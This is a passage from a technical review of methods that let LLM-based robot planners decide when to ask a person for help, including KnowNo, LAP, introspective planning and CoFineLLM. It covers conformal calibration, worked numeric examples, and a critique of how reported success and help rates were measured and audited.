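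Calibration then proceeds as usual, with the true set of valid actions in place of the single correct option. In a new scene, the system keeps every set whose score reaches the threshold, and the resulting collection includes the exact set of valid actions at the chosen rate. The proof is the same as for single actions, because the rank argument doesn't depend on what kind of answer the model scores.

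The robot acts alone only if the collection contains one set and that set contains one action. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 in the microwave scene, and the model gives 0.85 to the set with only the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the set with both bowls. Both sets reach the threshold, and together they contain two actions, so the robot asks for help even though the model strongly favoured the right answer.

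This rule makes needless questions hard to avoid, because any other set that reaches the threshold triggers a question. Several can reach it at once, since the model judges each set separately and the scores don't have to add up to 1. The guarantee is also harder to meet than KnowNo's, because a list that contains the intended action but omits another valid one counts as wrong, even though it is good enough for the user. In the direct tests on Mobile Manipulation, GPT-4's lists included the intended action in 99.5% of scenarios and were exact in 94.5%. A method that has to cover the exact list must therefore allow for a larger number of difficult cases, which lowers its threshold.

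Introspective planning still did better than two other planners calibrated the same way. It asked fewer needless questions at targets from 70% to 95% and overstepped less at every target. But the researchers found the sets very conservative and less useful than those from single-letter calibration, and left improvements to future work.

### Later approaches to the same problem

The extra guarantee may not be worth having in that form, since a user needs the intended action, not a complete list. A scoring method that divides confidence fairly among the valid actions would let builders keep the simpler guarantee and still get sets close to the direct planner's. The best method of Yuan and colleagues moves in this direction. It rates every option under each possible meaning of the instruction, so the model never has to choose one option when two are right.

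Like KnowNo, introspective planning can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, which Liang and colleagues consider a concern for safety-critical use. *Towards Reliable LLM-Based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin et al., 2025) estimates each kind separately. In kitchen and tabletop tests, its estimates matched the outcomes of the robot's actions more closely than existing methods' estimates did. With separate estimates, a robot could ask the person about an unclear instruction but retrieve more stored cases for an unfamiliar task.

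## Feasibility checks and fine-tuning

Introspective planning gets smaller prediction sets by having the model reason before it scores the options. LAP instead lowers the score of any action that looks impossible or unsafe, and CoFineLLM trains the model to keep the scores of wrong actions below the threshold.

### Multiplying confidence by feasibility

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, start from KnowNo's lettered options. They multiply each option's confidence score by a feasibility score, an estimate between 0 and 1 that the action is possible and safe in the scene:

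score = confidence × feasibility

The prediction set contains the options whose product exceeds the threshold. SayCan also multiplies two such numbers, but it needs a trained model for the second one, and LAP doesn't. Mullen and Manocha tested three sources for the feasibility score:

- **The object list.** The robot already has a text list of the objects it has detected. An action scores 1 if every object it names is on the list and 0 otherwise.
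- **A vision model.** The system asks a model that matches words to images how probable each named object is in the camera picture, and averages the answers. If the model finds the object in the same place as one already on the list, the score drops to 0, because the two names probably describe one thing.
- **A further prompt.** The language model reads the scene and one action, and answers whether the action is "possible and safe". The feasibility score is the probability of the answer "True".

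If a person asks for "my coffee cup" and the robot's list contains a mug, a table and a couch, the language model may still write "pick up the coffee cup" because those words were in the instruction.

| Option | Confidence | Feasibility from the object list | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coffee cup | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the mug | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Go to the table | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
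| Go to the couch | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| An option not listed here | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.30, KnowNo keeps the first two options and asks whether the person wants the coffee cup or the mug, although there is only one thing to fetch. LAP leaves only the mug, so the robot picks it up.

The object list can't distinguish between the two bowls in the microwave example, since both are on the counter and both actions score 1, but the further prompt can. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.05, their confidence scores fall from 0.44 and 0.41 to 0.42 and 0.02, and the robot no longer needs to ask. A designer can also add other conditions to this prompt, such as a rule that the robot must stay in one area.

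None of the three helps when the person might want either a Coke or a Sprite, because fetching either drink is possible and safe.

Mullen and Manocha have since revised the method. They posted versions in March and October 2024. The latest version, *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025), dates from June 2025, and they presented it at IROS, a robotics conference, that October. *LBAP* describes the calculation as Bayesian inference that draws on both the objects in the scene and the language model's general knowledge. Its main result is still a help rate more than 33% lower than that of earlier methods at a success rate of 70%. The detailed figures below come from the October 2024 version.

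The product in LAP resembles the one in Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well it fits the evidence. Unlike Bayes' rule, LAP does not then rescale the products to add up to 1. In the example, the products add up to 0.54, so rescaling would raise the mug's score from 0.36 to 0.67. Without rescaling, the prediction set can be empty even at a low threshold. If the model had assigned 0.90 to the absent coffee cup and only 0.06 to the mug, no option would reach 0.10 after the check. The robot would then have to ask for help, which is better than searching for a cup that isn't there.

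### What the comparison with KnowNo measures

Mullen and Manocha tested both methods on Ren and colleagues' tabletop and kitchen tasks, with GPT-4 as the language model. Their kitchen robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot without an arm. It drove to the object it had chosen, and a person put the object in its basket. A trial counted as a success if the robot indicated the correct actions, came within a metre of the target and faced it. The help rates are the shares of scenarios in which the robot asked for help.

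| Test | Feasibility score | Success rate | Help rate, KnowNo | Help rate, LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tabletop | Object list | 60% | 30.1% | 8.9% |
| Real robot in a kitchen | Object list × further prompt | 70% | 63% | 42% |

Neither method used a calibrated threshold in these tests. Mullen and Manocha tried thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.7, measured the success and help rates at each one, and compared the resulting curves. The 70% in the table is a point on both curves, not a target chosen in advance. This is a reasonable way to compare two kinds of score, because it shows which one needs fewer questions for the same success rate, but it doesn't test whether a builder could pick a threshold beforehand and get the success rate they wanted.

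The success rates in the table are also lower than most users would accept, though Mullen and Manocha report a similar reduction at most other success rates on the real robot. The area under each curve, which is roughly the average success rate over all help rates, rose from 0.699 to 0.780 in simulation and from 0.67 to 0.72 on the real robot. So for the same amount of help, LAP's success rate was higher on average by about 8 percentage points in simulation and 5 on the real robot. This improvement is more modest than the drop from 30.1% to 8.9% suggests.

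The researchers counted a request for help only when the set held more than one option, whereas KnowNo's robot also asks when the set is empty. High thresholds produce many empty sets, so both methods would interrupt people more often than the table shows, and LAP's help rate may rise more because its products are smaller. The kitchen tests also include the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", and one of the worked examples in the feasibility prompt marks putting a metal bowl in a microwave as "False". Some of LAP's gain on scenarios with a safety element may come from that example.

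In simulation, the object list worked better than either of the other two feasibility scores. Mullen and Manocha think this is because the list gives a definite 0 or 1, which separates the options more clearly. A much simpler rule, in which the model just labelled itself certain or uncertain, came close, succeeding 77% of the time with a help rate near LAP's.

These tests gave the robot a correct list of objects. In a trial with 20 scenarios, LLaVA, a model that describes images, produced the list instead, and in 4 scenarios it included objects that weren't there. The object-list check can't catch such errors because it relies on the list. The vision-model score was very useful for screening out the invented objects, but the object-list check still did better in the remaining scenarios.

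LAP's advantage over KnowNo was larger with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo than with GPT-4. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo for only the feasibility prompt raised the help rate by less than 4% on average, so a cheaper model can check feasibility.

### Calibrating the new scores

A builder can get KnowNo's guarantee with LAP's scores by recalibrating with the old labels. For each calibration scenario, the builder runs the feasibility check on the correct option, multiplies the result by the language model's probability for that option, and uses one minus the product as the nonconformity score. With 400 scenarios, this adds 400 short queries. In use, the robot needs one feasibility query for each candidate action, or four at every step.

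A threshold calibrated on confidence scores alone cannot be reused once those scores are multiplied by feasibility scores. Suppose that threshold was 0.30, and the correct action in a new scene has a confidence score of 0.32 and a feasibility score of 0.90. The product is about 0.29, so the action drops out of the prediction set. If this happens often, coverage falls below the target.

Multiplying confidence by feasibility shrinks the prediction sets only if it lowers the scores of wrong actions more than those of correct ones. If every option in every scene had a feasibility score of 0.90, recalibration would lower the threshold from 0.30 to 0.27 and the prediction sets would not change. At the new threshold, a wrong action with a feasibility score of 0.50 would need a confidence score of 0.54 to enter the set, compared with 0.30 before feasibility was included.

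A check that gives only 0 or 1 can reject a correct action over wording. If the robot's list has "mug" and the correct option says "cup", an exact word comparison scores that option 0. At the stricter level that KnowNo uses to guarantee 85%, the threshold is the 44th lowest score among 400 correct actions. If the check wrongly rejected 44 of them, the threshold would be 0 and the robot would always ask. The further prompt is less likely to cause this because it can give a doubtful action a low score above 0.

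### Training the model to produce smaller sets

*CoFineLLM* changes the language model itself. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action in each example, but takes no account of the threshold that conformal prediction will later apply. CoFineLLM adds a term for that threshold to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

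L = L_CE + λ × L_CP

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary fine-tuning. For one example it is −ln p, where p is the confidence score of the correct action. L_CP is the conformal penalty, and λ sets its weight. If r is the highest score of any wrong action and δ is the threshold, the penalty for one example is:

- r − δ, if both p and r are at least δ
- 0 otherwise

Training averages both terms over a small batch of examples. Three cases with a threshold of 0.20 and λ = 0.1 show how they work together:

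| Correct action | Strongest wrong action | Cross-entropy | Conformal penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.897 | 0 | 1.897 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.511 | 0.10 | 0.521 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |

In the first case, the correct action isn't in the prediction set. A smaller set wouldn't help, so the model only learns to raise the correct action's score. In the second case, the set contains the correct action and another action, and the penalty pushes the other action's score down towards the threshold. In the third case, the robot would already act correctly without asking.

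The right threshold changes as the model learns, so every ten training epochs the system scores a separate set of calibration scenarios with the current model and recomputes δ. It uses the lowest score in each scenario, as KnowNo does for longer plans. After training, the builder should calibrate the finished model on new scenarios, since the earlier ones influenced its training.

The researchers trained Gemma3-1B, a small language model from Google, on BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors. The model reads descriptions such as "You see a yellow ball 1 step left" and chooses among six actions: turning left, turning right, going forward, picking up, dropping and toggling. The missions range from going to one object to putting one object next to another, and training began with the simpler ones. The researchers used 4,000 scenarios for training, 400 for calibration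 and 400 for testing. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

They trained with a 95% target and then also tested the finished model at other targets. The help rates below are shares of steps.

| Target | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
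|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Before fine-tuning, every prediction set contained all six actions, and the robot asked for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate at the 95% target to 12.7%, and the conformal penalty lowered it by another 3 points with the same coverage. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty is still worth adding because it takes little extra work once the training data exist, but its benefit almost disappears at the 96% target.

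A heavier penalty didn't help. With λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the help rates were 9.7%, 10.1% and 11.5%.

### Why an earlier loss failed to train

The researchers also tried ConfTr, a loss that Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2022 for image classifiers. It penalises large prediction sets and those that omit the correct answer, but has no cross-entropy term. The model learned nothing from it and still asked for help at every step.

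The cause was a starting model that was confident and wrong. ConfTr replaces the yes-or-no test of whether an action is in the set with a number that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. Training relies on small changes to the model noticeably changing that number, but they barely change it when the confidence scores are close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the correct action has a confidence score, or probability p, of 0.001. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and a small increase in an action's raw score raises p by about p(1 − p) times as much, here about 0.001 times. With the settings used in the test, ConfTr's smooth number changes at most 2.5 times as fast as p, or 0.0025 times as fast as the raw score. The cross-entropy changes 1 − p times as fast as the raw score, or 0.999 times. Its signal is therefore at least about 400 times as strong, and it is strongest when the correct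 action's probability is lowest.

This explains why CoFineLLM could learn from the same starting point, but it doesn't show that CoFineLLM's conformal penalty is better than ConfTr's, because the two losses also differ in the cross-entropy term. A fairer test would have added cross-entropy to ConfTr, or started ConfTr from a model already improved by ordinary fine-tuning.

### Choosing between a check and more training

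LAP is much easier to add to an existing robot. It needs a few examples in a prompt and access to token probabilities, so it can work with a commercial model whose owner doesn't release the weights. However, the robot must make extra queries at every step, which the object list avoids.

CoFineLLM needs thousands of scenarios with the correct action marked at each step. A simulator can generate these, but people would need about 40 hours to label 4,000 scenarios at the speed Ren and colleagues reported for tasks with several steps. The builder also has to train the model with a custom loss, which usually requires open weights. In return, each step needs no extra queries, and a model as small as Gemma3-1B might run on the robot.

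We can't tell from the published help rates which method is better, because the tasks differ so much. In BabyAI-Text, the instructions state the goal, and the model struggles to find the next move. Turning left is nearly always possible and safe, so LAP's checks would rarely remove it. In the kitchen, many instructions leave the goal ambiguous, and more training can't change that.

The conformal penalty could even do harm there. Suppose a person is equally likely to want the Coke or the Sprite, the threshold is 0.40, and λ is 0.5. If the model gives each drink a probability of 0.50, the average loss is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.74. If it gives one drink 0.61 and the other 0.39, the prediction set never contains both, so the penalty is 0 and the average loss is 0.72. Training would then favour a model that picks a drink without asking. With λ at 0.1, the even split has the lower loss, so a small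 weight is safer. A small weight was also more effective in the published tests. Calibrating the finished model would still protect the success rate, but probably by lowering the threshold, which would bring back many of the questions.

Fine-tuning can also fail on requests that differ from the training examples. Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for the different parts of LAP. They kept some ambiguous wordings of each type, and one whole type of ambiguity, for testing. In simulation, help rates rose by 14% on average, largely because the model did worse on the ambiguities it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning the scoring step lowered help rates by less than 5%, but the robot asked more often about the held-back ambiguities. In the kitchen, where they had less data, a model fine-tuned to write the options couldn't handle the test tasks.

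They also found that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than GPT-4 without fine-tuning. That is weak evidence about fine-tuning, since GPT-4 was already the stronger model. The results on held-back ambiguities are more informative. *CoFineLLM* doesn't contradict them, because although its model kept its advantage in a different grid with unfamiliar objects, the missions were of the same four kinds as in training.

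Fine-tuning therefore seems best suited to a robot with a narrow job, where a simulator can produce examples of nearly every request. For a household robot that gets unexpected requests, a feasibility check is the safer first step. A builder can also use both, as long as the final calibration uses the fine-tuned model's scores after the check has changed them.

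## Measuring whether the promised success rate is met

A calibrated threshold doesn't guarantee the promised success rate if the builder applies it wrongly, for example by labeling scenarios carelessly, changing a prompt after calibration, or collecting the calibration scenarios somewhere unlike the robot's workplace. Running the robot on enough new scenarios and counting its successes would expose most of these mistakes. Many published tests are too small to detect a shortfall of less than about five percentage points.

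### How to audit a planner

The builder draws new scenarios from the same source as the calibration scenarios and leaves out any that helped set the threshold, choose a prompt or fill a knowledge base. The builder also keeps the model version, prompts and threshold fixed. Each scenario comes with a goal, so a short program can stand in for the person. The program picks the correct action if the prediction set contains it and halts the robot otherwise. The robot needs to move only if the builder also wants to measure task success.

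For each scenario, the builder records:

- whether every prediction set contained the correct action, which gives coverage
- whether the robot ended up with the right actions, which gives plan success
- whether the robot asked for help, and at how many steps
- whether it acted without asking and was wrong
- in physical tests, whether it also carried the actions out, which gives task success

A plan of several steps counts as one scenario, because the guarantee concerns whole plans.

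If the true success rate is p and the builder tests n independent scenarios, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The measured rate falls within one standard error of the true rate about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 19 times in 20. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Test scenarios | True rate 75% | True rate 85% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
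| 50 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

With 200 scenarios, the measured success rate of a planner that exactly meets an 85% target will usually be between 80% and 90%. With 50 scenarios and a 75% target, the range is about 63% to 87%.

A measured success rate of 85% is weak evidence that the true rate is at least 85%. To show that with 95% confidence, a planner has to succeed in 179 of 200 scenarios, or 89.5%. An audit needs about 480 scenarios to fail a planner with a true rate of 80% nine times out of ten, while failing one with a true rate of 85% only one time in twenty. Labelling that many scenarios takes under two hours at the speed Ren and colleagues reported for single-step tasks.

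These errors apply to one robot with one threshold. Researchers testing the method must also allow for the chance that the calibration set might be unusually easy or hard. With 400 calibration scenarios, 200 test scenarios and an uncorrected threshold for 85%, random variation in the two sets together gives a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points.

Averaging coverage over many random splits of the same pool of labelled scenarios is a good way to find errors in the code, but it can't show whether the scenarios resemble those the robot will meet. If 600 scenarios are repeatedly split at random into 400 for calibration and 200 for testing, the random splitting makes them exchangeable. The average coverage will therefore be very close to 85% for any set of scenarios, unless many scores tie.

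### KnowNo's own tests

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five other planners:

- Simple Set adds options from the highest letter score downwards until the scores add up to a chosen level.
- Ensemble Set does the same with scores from 20 repeated queries.
- Prompt Set has the model write out the prediction set, such as "A, C".
- Binary has the model label its chosen action "Certain" or "Uncertain".
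- No Help always takes the option with the highest score.

A user can adjust only the first two.

In simulation, the researchers ran each planner 200 times on each of three types of ambiguity: attribute, numeric and spatial. The target success rate was 85%, and KnowNo stayed closest to it overall. For the other planners, the gap grew as the instructions became more ambiguous, and Prompt Set succeeded in only 35% of the spatial trials.

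Closeness to the 85% target is a slightly odd measure. With KnowNo's correction for an unlucky calibration set, the intended average success rate is about 89%, so a planner that works as designed should usually score a few points above the target. It would then rate worse on this measure than a planner that scored exactly 85%.

The researchers also varied KnowNo's target success rate from 75% to 99% and plotted success against the amount of help. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Ensemble Set did well with small amounts of help but eventually stopped improving as help increased, because its 20 answers sometimes didn't include the correct option. Binary was competitive at some success rates, but a user couldn't adjust it to reach a different one.

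For the physical tests, they kept only Simple Set and No Help as comparisons. The help rates below are shares of scenarios.

| Test and planner | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 92% |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 100% |
| Toy food, No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
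| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

In the toy-food test, the robot arm had three items to sort, and KnowNo and Simple Set each had 50 trials. KnowNo produced a correct plan in 38 trials (76%). The arm failed to carry out one of those plans, so it completed the task in 37 trials (74%). The standard error on the 76% is about 6 points, so it was partly luck that the result came within a point of the target.

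The kitchen robot's plan success was 2 points above its target, but its task success was 9 points below the target because the robot failed to carry out some correctly chosen actions. Ren and colleagues don't state how many kitchen trials they ran, so we can't calculate a sampling error for either figure.

The two-armed robot had a help rate of 92% and a plan success rate of 84%, against a target of 85%. In ten physical trials, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with any true success rate from about 56% to more than 99%, so these trials show that the system runs but hardly test the guarantee.

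The comparison with No Help is the most convincing part of these results. Asking for help raised plan success by 35 points in the toy-food test and 25 points in the kitchen, much more than sampling error would produce in tests of a reasonable size.

### What "10 to 24% less help" means

Ren and colleagues report that their method reduced help by 10–24% compared with the baselines. These figures are percentage points, and the main comparison is with Simple Set. Help fell by 14 points in both the kitchen, from 81% to 67% of scenarios (about a sixth fewer questions), and the toy-food test, from 72% to 58% of steps. The 24-point reduction comes from the simulated tests, at certain success rates.

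The benefit in the toy-food test was smaller when measured by the share of tasks interrupted. Simple Set asked for help in all 50 trials and KnowNo in 46, a difference of 8 percentage points, which is below the quoted range. If the two planners were equally likely to ask, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both planners use the same letter scores and the researchers matched their plan success. They used simulation to find the Simple Set levels that achieved this match, which were 58% for the toy food and 76% for the kitchen. Someone using Simple Set would need labelled scenarios to find these levels, and could use them to calibrate a threshold instead.

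Simple Set asks for help more often than KnowNo because it adds options until their combined score reaches a set level, even if the last one scores low. Suppose the best option scores 0.70 and the next 0.12. At a level of 76%, Simple Set includes both, so the robot asks. With a threshold of 0.21, KnowNo keeps only the first, so the robot acts. In one kitchen scenario, the person wanted the robot to put away an expired soda, and the only correct option was to put the orange soda in the recycling bin. KnowNo kept only that option, while Simple Set also kept the option of putting the orange soda in the compost bin.

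The 10–24% therefore measures only the gain from replacing one rule for building sets with another. The later results with introspective planning suggest that KnowNo was still far from asking the fewest questions possible.

### Liang and colleagues' reruns

*Introspective Planning* gives a second set of measurements, because its researchers ran KnowNo again alongside their own calibrated planner. These are the success rates for a target of 85%, each from 200 test scenarios:

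| Scenarios and model | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Manipulation, GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Mobile Manipulation, GPT-4 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Safe Mobile Manipulation, GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Safe Mobile Manipulation, GPT-4 | 84.5% | 87.5% |

None of these results alone contradicts the promised success rate. A planner with a true success rate of exactly 85% would score 83.0% or lower in about one test in four.

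But the threshold should have included a safety margin. Liang and colleagues used the same calibration settings as KnowNo, which lead to an average coverage of 89.0%. They don't compare their results with that figure, but we can do so from their published settings:

1. The true coverage of a planner calibrated this way varies with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, from the Beta(357, 44) distribution.
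2. Testing on 200 scenarios adds a sampling error of about 2.2 points.
3. Together, these give a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 2.2²) ≈ 2.7 points.

A result of 83.0% is therefore 2.2 standard deviations below the expected value. Under the exact distribution, the chance of a result of 83.0% or lower is about 2%, compared with 6% for 84.5% or lower, 9% for 85.0% or lower, and 31% for 87.5% or lower.

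We can't multiply these chances, because the planners may have shared many scenarios and tended to fail on the same ones. Still, all eight results are below 89%, and the chance of eight results this low is at most the chance of the least likely one, about 2%. With an uncorrected threshold, the expected result would be 85.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and a result of 83.0% or lower would occur more than one time in four.

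The results fit an uncorrected threshold much better than a corrected one, but several explanations remain possible:

- The researchers may have computed the threshold without the margin, although they list the 1% setting.
- The test scenarios may be slightly harder than the calibration scenarios, if someone wrote or selected the two collections separately.
- The test may be stricter than the calibration. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest score. If the test counts only the one the user had in mind, some sets that would pass by the first standard fail by the second.
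- Many scenarios may be variations on a few templates. Such scenarios tend to succeed or fail together, so the results would vary more than the calculation allows.
- The results may simply be unlucky.

Publishing the rank behind each threshold would confirm or rule out the first explanation, and publishing the nonconformity scores for both collections would help test the second.

Ren and colleagues' results raise the same question, but less sharply. Their kitchen planners had success rates of 86% or 87% with three language models, and their two-armed robot had a rate of 84%, all below 89%. For the toy-food test, which had a target of 75%, the correction selects the 321st score and gives an average coverage of 80%, but the measured figure was 76%. That test had 50 trials and the number in the others is unknown, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

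### Success far above the target

The results in *CoFineLLM* differ from their targets in the opposite direction. The researchers call the measured figure the coverage rate and average it over three runs.

| Target | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

With 400 calibration scenarios and no ties, a target of 85% should give an average coverage of no more than 85.25%. CoFineLLM's coverage is almost 12 points higher. Chance can't account for the gap, because the standard error for a single run with 400 test scenarios is about 2.5 points, including variation from the calibration set. The correction for an unlucky calibration set wouldn't account for it either, since it would raise the average only to 89%.

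The upper limit applies to how often the prediction sets contain the actions labelled as correct. *CoFineLLM* instead defines its coverage rate as the share of missions in which the planner produces a correct plan, with a user's help whenever a set contains more than one action. The upper limit does not apply to this rate, which measures plan success.

Plan success can exceed coverage if the user supplies actions that aren't in the set. This can't explain the whole gap, because at the 85% target the robot asked a question in only 7.8% of missions. Even if the user had corrected a failing plan in all of those missions, plan success would have reached only about 93%.

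The robot may also act when its set is empty. The same research group's earlier planners, HERACLEs and S-ATLAS, assume that the highest-scoring action is always in the set. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the correct action has the highest score, 0.60. No action reaches the threshold, so the step counts as uncovered, but a robot that takes the top action anyway will be right. The published set sizes are compatible with the robot acting this way. At the 85% target, 1.0% of steps had more than one action in the set and the average set size was 1.010, so either empty sets hardly ever occurred or the researchers counted them as sets of one.

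A third possibility is that the test accepts plans that the labels leave out. For example, a robot can reach a ball two steps ahead and one step to the right by going forward first or turning right first. If the labels contain only one route but the test accepts any route that completes the mission, the robot can succeed even when its prediction set lacks the labelled action.

If the robot acts on empty sets or the test accepts other routes, the robot's success rate is unlikely to fall much below the model's success rate without help. A model that plans 96% of missions correctly by itself will succeed at about that rate even if the user sets a target of 85%. This would explain why measured success rose only from 97.0% to 99.0% as the target rose from 85% to 96%.

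Raising the target from 85% to 96% increased the share of missions with at least one question from 7.8% to 61.7%. A user who chose 96% because they wanted that success rate would therefore be interrupted in about eight times as many missions as at the 85% setting, where the success rate was already above 96%. The planner met the guarantee at every target, since the guarantee sets only a minimum, but the target was a poor guide to the actual success rate.

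HERACLEs and S-ATLAS also exceeded every target in the tests described earlier, by 1 to 5 points. Those gaps are smaller, and some are within sampling error.

### What other groups found when they repeated the tests

While setting up the tabletop tests for LAP, Mullen and Manocha wrote to Ren's team and learned two details missing from KnowNo's description of the tests. In the numeric tests, the robot always had to move blocks, and all the blocks were the same colour, so only the number was in doubt. More importantly, KnowNo used a different prompt for each type of ambiguity, with worked examples of that type.

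This doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because Ren and colleagues tested the three types separately and could use the same prompt for calibration and testing within each type. But KnowNo's help rates in these tests apply to a robot whose prompt matched the kind of vagueness in its next instruction. A household robot wouldn't know in advance whether the next instruction will be vague about a number or a location.

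Mullen and Manocha used a single prompt for all three types, which is closer to real use. They tried several prompts and kept the best one, though the choice mattered little as long as the examples covered every type. They don't report a comparison of KnowNo with matched prompts and with a single prompt in otherwise identical tests, so the size of the advantage of matched prompts is unknown.

The kitchen tests are probably less affected, because the published prompt for writing options mixes examples of several kinds. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) reran KnowNo on the 300 kitchen tasks that Ren's team released, using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the original, older GPT-3.5 model. The success rate was 79% and the help rate 80%, compared with 87% and 86% in the original tests.

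Ivanova and colleagues call their findings consistent with the original. That is defensible given the small number of tasks, but their success rate was 8 points lower, which is not a close match. If they calibrated on 100 of the tasks and tested on the other 200, an uncorrected 85% target would give a standard error of about 4.3 points, and 79% would be 1.4 standard errors below the target. A shortfall of that size is not unusual, but the result is weak evidence for the guarantee.

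They also built a harder collection of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. One task in each pair is clear, such as pouring coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other is ambiguous, such as pouring it into a mug when there are several. They calibrated KnowNo, LAP and a method based on repeated sampling on 100 examples and tested them on 800. All three did poorly, and the robot usually either asked for help on every task or never asked. The simple rule in which the model labels itself certain or uncertain found the intended action more often in most cases.

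These results are hard to read as a failure of conformal prediction. Calibration should compensate for a poor model by making the sets larger. If the sets often lack the right action after calibration on similar tasks, either the model didn't list it or the measure missed it. Ivanova and colleagues searched the options in each set for keywords from the user's intended action. By this measure, a planner that always took the model's first choice scored zero in every test, even with GPT-4 and clear instructions, so the measure seems very strict.

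The calibration examples were also balanced across the three types of ambiguity, whereas only 15.5% of the pairs in the full collection concern safety. This difference is probably too small to explain the results.

The pairs are more useful for checking whether a robot asks for help for the right reasons. KnowNo's prediction set was larger for the ambiguous task than for the clear one in only 16% of pairs with GPT-4 and 27% with GPT-3.5. A planner can meet its target success rate while asking about the wrong instructions, which an audit that counts only successes would miss.

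### What a credible report should state

Most of the doubts above would disappear if researchers published a few more details. A report on a calibrated planner should state:

- the target, the accepted chance of a bad calibration set, and the rank or threshold that resulted
- how many scenarios served for calibration and for testing, where they came from, and whether any of them influenced the prompts or the model
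- the exact models and prompts, including whether the prompt changes with the type of instruction
- coverage, plan success and task success as separate figures, each with its number of trials
- what the robot does when the set is empty, and whether the person may name an action outside the set
- the help rate per step and per scenario, together with the success rate of the same planner when it never asks
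- how often the robot acted without asking and was wrong
- results for each type of instruction and for short and long plans, since Lin and colleagues found that averages over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only in the later steps

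## New settings, human mistakes and unsafe options

A planner that passes an audit in one kitchen may miss its target success rate in another. The guaranteed rate is an average over all scenarios and depends on people answering the robot's questions correctly. Fetching the wrong drink and putting metal in a microwave count equally as failures.

### When the setting changes

The threshold stays the same when the robot moves to a new place, but the model's scores may change. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scenarios, the correct action reached the threshold of 0.30 in 16. If the model scored every correct action 0.10 lower in a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, the correct action would reach the threshold in only 14 of the 19. The robot can't detect this drop from its scores, because they don't show which action is correct. It also may not ask for help more often, because when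 a wrong action is the only one to reach the threshold, the robot takes that action without asking.

*Introspective Planning* includes a test on 100 scenarios with new objects and instructions. KnowNo kept its 85% target, while the direct introspective planner has no target.

| Planner | Success, familiar | Success, novel | Help rate, familiar | Help rate, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 74.5% | 86.0% |
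| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 61.0% |
| Introspective, direct, GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 88.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Introspective, direct, GPT-4 | 99.5% | 92.0% | 68.5% | 65.0% |

With 100 scenarios, an 85% success rate has a standard error of 3.6 points, so KnowNo's success rates may not have changed. The direct planner with GPT-4 did get worse, going from 1 failure in 200 scenarios to 8 in 100, a difference that would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Its knowledge base probably held fewer cases that resembled the new instructions. It still succeeded more often than KnowNo, but a builder who relied on the test with familiar scenarios would have expected far fewer failures.

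*CoFineLLM* moved its planner from a grid with keys, balls and boxes to a smaller one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the threshold from the first grid, with its 95% target. Over 80 scenarios, the planner succeeded in 98.1% of missions, compared with 95.1% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one new environment, which may have been easy. It had 15 cells where the original had 36, so the missions were probably shorter. CoFineLLM also asked for help at 6.0% of steps, down from 9.7%, whereas a harder setting should make it ask more often. The ordinary model lost 3.6 points in the new environment and stayed above 95% only because it had started at 98.7%. With the same drop, a planner that started close to its target would have missed it.

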